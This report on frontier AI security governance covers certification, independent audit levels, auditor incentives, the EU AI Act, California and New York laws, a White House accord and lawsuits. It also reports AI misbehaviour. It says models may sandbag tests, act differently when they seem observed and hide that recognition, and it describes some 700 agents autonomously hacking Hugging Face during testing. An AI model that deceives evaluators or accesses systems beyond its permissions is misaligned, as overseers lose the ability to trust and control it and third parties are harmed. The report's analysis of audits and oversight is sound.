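The paper acknowledges that its ratings depended on the researchers' judgment, and that the UK toolkit and ALTAI are meant to protect people's rights and promote trustworthy AI, not to serve as security standards. The study did not cover ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001, so it provides no evidence of how good those standards are.

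Its examples of vague wording are more useful than its scores. The NIST framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and the UK toolkit calls for "appropriate" technical measures. An auditor has little basis for failing a company for exceeding acceptable limits if the company sets those limits itself.

### Safety frameworks and international standards compared

Developers' safety frameworks are more specific than most standards about which AI capabilities are dangerous. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the University of Oxford and other institutions, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for managing risk. It focused on ISO 31000, a general standard, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI, and not on ISO/IEC 42001.

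Some frameworks also provide for outside experts to test the safeguards, a step these standards rarely mention. The standards are better at making a company explain why it chose a threshold, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether its safeguards work. They also separate the managers who handle a risk from the people who oversee them, and require enough resources for the work. Most of the frameworks are vague about resources or don't mention them, which is a serious weakness if a company tends to put capability first.

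Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. A new standard could take its thresholds from the frameworks and, like ISO 31000, require companies to justify them. This would be more useful to an auditor than either approach is now. But ISO reviews its standards only every five years, and developers revise their frameworks much more often, so the standard would probably have to leave the exact thresholds to a document that experts could update between reviews.

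### Whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches

Most research on the effects of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates measures share prices or profits. Özmen and colleagues review several of these studies, whose results conflict. A 2011 study of 32 US companies and a 2016 study of 25 European and US companies found no clear benefit to share prices. A 2019 study of 111 certification announcements found that share prices rose, perhaps because investors expected fewer breaches. A 2022 study of 143 US-listed companies linked certification to higher profits and productivity.

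None of these results shows whether attackers succeeded less often. Investors know little about a company's defences and could be wrong about what a certificate means. Well-run companies may also be more likely both to seek certificates and to make money.

The Korean figures count breaches, but they don't include a comparison with similar uncertified companies. About 10 percent of certified companies had breaches, and the figure might have been higher without certification. Large companies with a lot of personal data are attractive targets, and they may also be more likely to get certified.

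Organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate are 92 percent less likely to claim on their insurance than those without one, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. This is the most encouraging figure, but it comes from a different kind of scheme from ISO certification and SOC 2. Cyber Essentials focuses on five areas of technical protection against common attacks. Companies assess themselves for the basic certificate, while the Plus version adds independent testing, according to DSIT, the UK's technology department. Both need renewing every year.

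That is a very large difference, though some of it may exist because careful organisations are more likely to apply. Even if the certificate causes most of the difference, the result supports schemes that prescribe particular safeguards. It is much weaker evidence for ISO/IEC 27001, which lets a company choose its own safeguards, and it has little bearing on attacks by foreign states.

South Korea may eventually provide better evidence. The government will decide which companies need certificates based on their revenue and how much data they hold. Researchers could then compare breaches at companies just above and just below the threshold, since these companies should be similar in most other ways.

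### The case for certificates

Defenders of certification argue that it helps people in different companies work together, brings in an outside auditor, and gives customers something to ask for. They don't claim that it proves a company is secure. Governments have also been slow to offer an alternative. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that laws such as the EU's AI Act struggle to keep up with the technology, and that standards had given his company a structure for managing AI risk, data security and privacy.

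If a developer and its cloud provider both use ISO's terms, they can agree on who owns a risk and what evidence each must give the other without first inventing their own system. Regulators can build on the same terms.

Outside auditors also notice things that employees have stopped noticing, such as accounts that should have been closed years ago. Their visits give the security team a deadline that product managers can't easily postpone. If a launch and an audit fall in the same month, a security manager can point out that the company may lose its certificate, which is a stronger argument than a general warning about risk. Auditors have a reason to be lenient with paying clients, but accreditation limits how lenient they can be.

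Pressure from buyers is probably the main reason developers get certified. In the Finnish study, 35 of 97 technology firms held ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, and many advertised them on their websites and in their annual reports. Buyers could also press developers to include training clusters and test environments in the scope of certification, which ISO/IEC 27001 already allows without a new standard. A bank has little reason to insist on this, but a government that buys AI for its armed forces has much more, because a foreign state that stole the weights could look for weaknesses in the model those forces use.

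## Independent audits designed for frontier AI developers

Even if a government required an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covering a developer's training cluster, the certificate would not set a minimum level of security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that independent experts examine a developer's private systems and records to check whether its safety and security claims are true. They would also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Miles Brundage has founded AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

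### Why publication is not enough

Brundage and colleagues think that developers should publish more but can't earn outsiders' trust by publishing alone. Much of what outsiders need to know, such as how a company guards its weights, has to stay confidential. Few readers have the expertise to interpret the rest, and readers can't tell whether the company left out bad results.

The problem may get worse. Developers may keep their most dangerous models for internal use, where outsiders can't test them. A more capable model might also perform badly in a test on purpose. If it did, evaluators could learn little about what it can do from its answers alone.

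A developer's own testers have access that outsiders lack, but managers trying to meet a launch date may press them to narrow a test or approve a model early. OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4 Omni, for example, reportedly took only a week in 2024. Outside testers from the UK and US governments have found safety problems that developers missed in unreleased models, and the developers fixed them before release.

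### What an auditor would see

The auditor would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can be misleading. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer whose certificate covered only its customer product, secured that product well but its training cluster poorly. A company may also run dozens of versions of its models, some with fewer safeguards than the public version. A model can also suddenly become riskier if engineers relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool.

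Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and the systems around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Auditors might need versions of the models without their usual refusals, or access to the weights. They would also compare the computing power the company has with its records of how it used that power. A large gap could mean poor records or an undisclosed model.

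Auditors can find evidence of decisions in meeting notes, incident reports and release checklists, but they also need to talk to staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks access to people matters most. He says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

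### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who sees more can be more confident. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews, the company's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
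| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of logs, incident records, unredacted safety documents, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, relevant internal messages, extensive continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
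| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

These levels are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels, which describe how strong a company's protection is. An AAL describes how sure the auditor is about that protection, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company is only at SL1.

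Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and, in the near term, AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. An AAL-2 audit would cost around a million dollars, which is very little compared with a training run. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but hoped heavy investment might make both possible in 2027. They designed AAL-4 for arms control cases such as an agreement between the US and China in which each side expects the other to cheat.

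### One claim, from assertion to verdict

Suppose Larkfield says "our weights are protected to SL3", which on RAND's scale means they should be safe from criminal gangs and insiders. It hires an auditor to check the claim at AAL-2.

The auditor first has to settle what the claim means. Larkfield had only its released model in mind, but the auditor insists that the claim cover every copy of every recent model, including checkpoints and any copies in customers' data centres. Before looking at the evidence, she writes down what would count as success: a complete registry of copies, two approvals for every new copy, and an alarm that somebody answers within an hour.

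Larkfield's policies meet all three conditions on paper. An AAL-1 auditor might read them, interview the head of security and report no glaring problems. At AAL-2 the auditor also tests whether the company does what its policies describe. The registry lists 40 copies of the weights, but the computing records show a job using a 41st, an old checkpoint on the research cluster. In a sample of 60 approvals, two have only one name. A specialist then logs in as an ordinary researcher and copies a dummy file the size of the weights. The alarm goes off in four minutes, but nobody answers it until morning.

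The auditor concludes in her draft that the evidence does not support the claim. Larkfield can correct factual errors and add evidence, but it can't choose the conclusion. It deletes the stray checkpoint, changes the software so that no one can make a copy alone, and hires night staff. After a second test, the auditor reports that she found no way for a criminal gang or an insider to copy the weights from the systems she examined.

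The auditor's report names the systems she did not examine and the conditions under which her verdict lapses, such as the opening of a new data centre. Larkfield's board gets the full report, and the public gets a summary with her statement that it is fair. If Larkfield had refused her access to the cluster without a good reason, she should have counted that against the company, as financial auditors do.

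### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Larkfield could have given the auditor a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. Engineers use safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case supports its main claim with smaller claims that together would make it true. Larkfield's smaller claims might be that the company knows where every copy is, that nobody can make a copy alone, and that staff would stop an attempted theft in time. Each needs its own evidence, such as the registry or the result of a break-in test.

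This layout makes it easier to find the weak point. Once the auditor discovers the 41st copy, the first claim fails, and the main claim fails with it, however good the alarms are. But the company writes the case and will naturally choose evidence in its own favour, so at AAL-2, auditors would verify most or all of it themselves.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a developer should not be allowed to develop or deploy a high-risk system if its safety case is weak. A regulator would set a limit for each kind of risk, and the developer would first have to show that the risk was below the limit. The paper's example limits included 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

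The evidence would cover how the model behaves, how it works internally and how the developer built it. In one suggested test, the developer would receive several models that produce identical outputs, some of them trained to deceive, and would have to identify the deceptive ones from their internal workings. The developer would also present evidence on its information security, safety culture and emergency plans.

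The main attraction of this approach is that uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous no longer counts in favour of releasing it. The company that wants to sell the model has to find out, and it is in the best position to do so.

The numbers are much harder to defend. Wasil and colleagues offered them only as illustrations and did not say what period they covered. The period matters because a risk of 1 in 100,000 per day adds up to about 1 in 270 over a year. US nuclear regulators can ask for reactor designs whose cores would suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years, because engineers know a good deal about how reactors fail. Nobody has comparable data on AI and biological weapons. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case. A regulator would have had to either block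 every advanced model or accept guesses about the risk.

Security is a more practical place to start shifting the burden of proof to developers. A developer can't yet prove that its model will never help build a weapon, but it can show who has access to the weights and what happened when a tester tried to steal them.

### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Larkfield chose and paid its auditor, so she had a reason to be lenient if she wanted to work there again. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

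Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year. The regulator certified the auditors, could strike them off for false reports, and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

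The trial covered 473 plants in and around two cities over two years. The researchers left 240 under the old system and placed 233 under a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
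- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The true figure was 59 percent, according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the old audits falsely reported a reading within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80 percent.

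Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives, rather than a few dishonest firms, caused the false reports. The trial can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because every plant in the new system got all of them.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but the reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to punish a bad result severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where a reading was only slightly too high.

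### Applying the Gujarat reforms to a few giant clients

| Question | Old system in Gujarat | New system in Gujarat | Proposal for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random | Not settled; standard contracts would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | Not settled; at AAL-3, someone other than the developer |
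| Who accredits? | The regulator | The regulator | A new accreditation programme |
| Who re-checks? | Almost nobody | Independent engineers | An oversight body with government backing |

Paying auditors independently of the developer should be the easiest reform to copy. With so few developers, a regulator or industry body could collect a levy from each and pay the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having insurers pay, since insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, before payment by the developer became standard in the audit market.

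Random assignment would work less well for frontier AI developers. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms served hundreds of plants, and a visit took about a day. An auditor may need months to learn how one AI company works, so reassigning auditors every year would waste much of that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings. If only three or four firms can do the work, a developer will also have a good idea of which might be next.

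A small market also makes auditors depend too much on each client. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of their fees. An AI auditor that earned equal fees from each client would need at least ten clients to keep each one's share at or below 10 percent, and there may not be ten frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues concede that the threshold might have to be higher for AI auditors. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and require a waiting period for people who move between the auditor and that company.

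On the other hand, an auditor with a few famous clients has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but point out that in the US these incentives did not keep reporting reliable without oversight. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 even though one of the world's largest accounting firms audited it.

Repeating the measurements is probably the most valuable part of the reform and the hardest to apply to AI developers. Engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but honest, competent teams that try to break into the same company may find different weaknesses. A second team could still repeat particular steps, such as comparing the registry with the computing records, and an auditor who expected this would be less likely to skip them.

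Someone would have to organise the repeat checks. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, with the power to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm, which certified Anthropic, sells accredited AI audits and would presumably gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but this interest doesn't invalidate her question.

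### What even a good audit can miss

An honest auditor can still give a clean report to a company with a serious weakness. Suppose a company made 2,000 copies of its model weights in a year and one lacked a second approval. An auditor who samples 60 copies at random has a 3 percent chance of finding it. Even if 20 copies lacked approval, the same sample would miss all of them more than half the time. Software could check every entry in the log, but a thief's copy might not be in the log. Similarly, a failed break-in test shows only that one team did not get in with the time and tools it had.

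Rewards for whistleblowers could help, because an employee may know about a copy that auditors would not find by sampling. Letting auditors follow up anything suspicious, instead of working through a fixed list, could also help.

A model can also mislead an auditor. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, reported that frontier models behaved differently depending on who they seemed to be talking to, and were somewhat more cautious with supposed employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce told Krywko that newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Chiodo proposes observing models when they don't appear to expect a test. Steinhardt replies that random samples of ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen.

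Few people are qualified to do these audits. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside evaluation of frontier AI. There are many more conventional security testers, but fewer know how to protect model weights or detect poisoned training data. The proposal would combine specialists from several firms under one lead auditor and train academics to join them. If governments required thorough audits before enough people could do them, many of the audits would probably be quick and superficial.

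Giving auditors deep access also makes leaks more likely. Security audits are especially sensitive because the full report lists the company's weaknesses. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on monitored computers at the developer's premises and letting each specialist see only part of the system. Cryptography may eventually let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing anything else. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have taken part in trials of secure hardware that keeps both the model and the tests private, but the trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

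The last difficulty is time. An audit that takes four months may describe a model that customers no longer use. Brundage and colleagues would match the checks to the speed of change:

| What changes | When to check it |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, general security | Once or twice a year |
| Training runs, releases, serious incidents | Each time one happens |
| Model behaviour, filters, system settings | Continuously, with automated monitoring |

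A verdict would lapse or drop to a lower level when the facts behind it changed. For Larkfield's weights, software could alert the auditor whenever a new copy appeared or someone switched off the two-approval rule. This is much better than a yearly visit, but someone still has to decide which changes matter, and there is no agreed way to do so. The alert threshold must be low enough to catch a single setting change that exposes the weights, without producing more alerts than auditors can review. The monitoring software also needs protection, since an intruder or a dishonest manager would want to disable it first.

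### Audits so far and the right to publish

Brundage and colleagues count a review by the research organisation METR among the first AAL-1 audits. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, including the company's methods, test results and description of its safeguards. METR also read the unredacted version of a safety document, so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. In an analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used OpenAI's private statements about its expectations to estimate how capable later models might be.

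When OpenAI prepared to release the weights of its gpt-oss model, outside reviewers critiqued drafts of its risk assessment and made recommendations. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. As competitors, they have a good reason to look for faults, but they are hardly independent.

These reviews mainly assessed what models might do, not whether someone could steal them. As of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety and security culture. Participation is also uneven. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit.

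*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. How much the public learns from these audits will depend largely on the contracts, which are usually confidential. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

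A month earlier, Dario Amodei had offered to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

This would go further than the earlier reviews, but critics object to both parts of the offer. Chiodo warns that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be a political and commercial question. Some redactions are clearly necessary, such as those that hide an unrepaired security flaw. But a description of a security failure is almost always security-sensitive, so Anthropic could remove the worst findings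 without breaking its own rule. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to arbitration or a standards body, so that the audited company would not make the final decision.

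## What laws and government agreements now require

Unlike an auditor's contract, a law binds a developer without its consent. Two laws on the security of frontier models, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, were in force by December 2026. New York's RAISE Act was due to follow on 1 January 2027. The US government had a voluntary agreement with six companies. State attorneys general and nonprofits were suing developers under older laws written for other purposes.

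The AI Act requires developers to have adequate security, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish a security policy and follow it. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer with the poorly guarded training cluster, publishes a policy promising "access controls appropriate to the risk", and a researcher there steals the weights. The EU could fine Larkfield for inadequate protection whatever its policy promised. California would have to show that Larkfield broke its promise, which is hard when the promise is so vague. It would be much easier if Larkfield had promised to meet SL3.

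### The EU's duty to protect the model

The AI Act's security duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

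The word "adequate" is open to interpretation, so the Commission's Code of Practice gives more detail. A developer that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't sign has to show this some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

Signatories first set a security goal, which names the attackers their safeguards should stop. The goal must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to SL3 on RAND's scale, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do. Signatories then adopt the safeguards in the Code's security appendix, or others that achieve the same objectives.

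This is stricter than ISO/IEC 27001, because a company can't decide to tolerate theft by its own staff. Anthropic would have trouble defending its exclusion of sophisticated insiders from ASL-3. But each company makes the initial judgment about whether to expect attacks by foreign states, which are the attackers that developers have the weakest commercial reasons to stop.

The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but it makes less sense for containment, because a model that escapes a test environment can damage other people's computers even if a better model is available for free.

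The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to fix problems and impose fines, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before their release and restrict access to them.

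The duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, has since postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect as planned in August 2026.

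The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A developer that gives incorrect or misleading answers can be fined. There is no public record so far of a fine for poor security.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began. That may be enough, since there are few frontier developers to watch. But experts in testing models may not know how to inspect a data centre, and the developers can pay both kinds of expert far more than the Office can.

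The Office also has separate channels for complaints from the public, complaints from companies that build on a developer's model, and confidential reports from whistleblowers. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, and called on the Office to use its powers more actively. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI published its post one day after it found the link, so even a report made on time might not have reached the Office any sooner. An inspection in June, when OpenAI's staff let the test continue, could have helped more, but the Commission had no power to order one until August.

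It is also unclear how far the Act covers a case like this. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Signatories to the Code commit to protecting their models throughout the life cycle, including development, but a court might decide that a model with no planned release falls outside the Act altogether. The Commission has a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, because it was a commercial product.

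### California's duty to publish and comply

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Like the EU, California uses training compute as a rough proxy for danger, so a company with unusually efficient methods could build a very capable model without reaching the threshold.

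SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders, and how it manages catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The law sets no minimum for either. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. A developer could therefore lower its target from SL3 to SL2, explain that SL3 was slowing its research, and remain in compliance.

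Still, a developer that breaks its framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, can now face a penalty under the law. Employees who report a serious danger or a violation have legal protection against retaliation. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

SB 53 doesn't require an audit, and California has no inspectors who visit developers. The state depends on what companies report, what employees reveal and what the attorney general can obtain by subpoena. The law also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. If a company's framework promises two approvals for every copy of its model weights, a single skipped approval violates it. The same lapse probably wouldn't violate a framework that promises only "robust access controls."

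Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. In the invented example about security spending, the level of security that was best for society left the company $47 million worse off. Even if California caught every violation, it would have to impose 47 maximum fines to offset that amount. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, so an 8 percent chance of that fine would be enough to offset the $47 million.

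### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger SB 53

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico story cited by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily, though it seems like the kind of event such a rule should cover.

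This is because the definition of a reportable incident includes theft of weights or loss of control over a model only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Under this definition, a developer whose model weights were stolen would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt, however capable the model.

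In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. This was a considerable change, since OpenAI had once opposed SB 53. Its proposed definition is still narrow, covering conduct that could bypass another party's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". A model that broke into a hospital's computers and shut them down without reading any files might not qualify.

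### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, came closer to requiring developers to be secure. It would have required appropriate cybersecurity protections and prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced most of these provisions with a framework requirement like California's.

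New York's final law is somewhat stronger than SB 53. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and issue rules. A permanent office with experts could ask better questions about a framework than an attorney general's staff who also handle consumer fraud and other cases. But the state can't enforce any of this until January 2027.

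### The White House accord

The White House has taken a different approach. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". It doesn't create any legal requirements. It contains four commitments, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

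- Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in training and in use, and should ensure that models don't hack or access other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board should oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditors.

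The accord covers models during training, which is when OpenAI's controls failed. It also addresses the lack of internal audit that Stelling and colleagues found in most developers' frameworks. But its reported commitments focus on what models might do and don't specifically mention the theft of model weights.

The commitments had no dates at first. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for their technical controls by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording makes this the weakest of the commitments. As Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.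 A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December under a narrow contract with no end date.

Defenders of the accord can point to its speed. If the companies meet their deadlines, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing. The EU gained its powers over frontier developers two years after the AI Act entered into force. Congress has moved even more slowly, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI. A short agreement is also easier to revise than a law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

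The accord relies on outside auditors to examine companies' AI models. Trump argued that outsiders would find such complex models very hard to examine, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But auditors who can examine them for a company could also do so for a regulator.

Trump called the accord morally binding, and no one has announced a way to enforce it. The companies will write the minimum standards that their own auditors presumably use, so the auditors may have no basis for rejecting weak rules, as with ISO/IEC 27001. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

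The accord might still help a little with that race. All six companies made the same promises on the same day, so none had to go first. In the two-company game, this matters only if the advantage of skipping security is small or if companies can see who has kept their promises. Public audit results would help them see this, but the reported commitments don't require them to publish any.

### The nonprofit suit against OpenAI

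Liability applies after harm has happened. A court can punish a company for bad security even if no regulator wrote a rule about it, and that threat should encourage other companies to be careful. The Hugging Face break-in is becoming the first serious test of this kind of liability.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST sued on its own behalf and wants a court order, not damages, though Duball calls the case a class action. The order would forbid OpenAI and its AI agents from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation.

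LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. It also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property themselves.

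LASST was not hacked itself, so the harm it claims is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court allowed a medical association to sue an insurer on a similar theory in 2023, which makes the argument more plausible. Hugging Face would be a more natural plaintiff, but LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the company wasn't taking action, citing "structural reasons". He may mean that a company that hosts models for the big developers has a lot to lose by suing one.

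### Fault when nobody gave the order

About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to LASST's complaint, and there is no evidence that any employee told them to do it. OpenAI still can't defend itself by arguing that the agents did the hacking by themselves. A California law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from escaping responsibility by showing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

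AB 316 helps LASST less than it first appears to, because it removes only one defence. LASST still has to prove every part of its claim, including that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI can still dispute what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable. AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI could reply that its agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST.

LASST could try to prove knowledge in two ways. First, it could argue that the agents' knowledge counts as the company's, since one agent described the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking" in its reasoning. Courts often attribute employees' knowledge to their employer, but an AI agent isn't an employee, and a judge may not want to be the first to treat it like one. Second, LASST could rely on what people at OpenAI knew. Staff had seen models on the internet in May, and in July they restarted the tests two days after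 taking a compromised internal service offline. This suggests OpenAI should have known the danger, but it is weaker evidence that anyone knew the agents would attack another company.

Negligence fits these facts better, because a plaintiff need only show that the company failed to take reasonable care. But Hugging Face would probably have to bring that claim itself. English law has a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* that the relevant criminal statute dates from 1990, and asks whether releasing a harmful system recklessly or negligently should be an offence.

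OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". No ruling had come to light by early December.

### California's own suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 and doesn't face the same problem with standing. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that OpenAI ignored its internal policies and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. It also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

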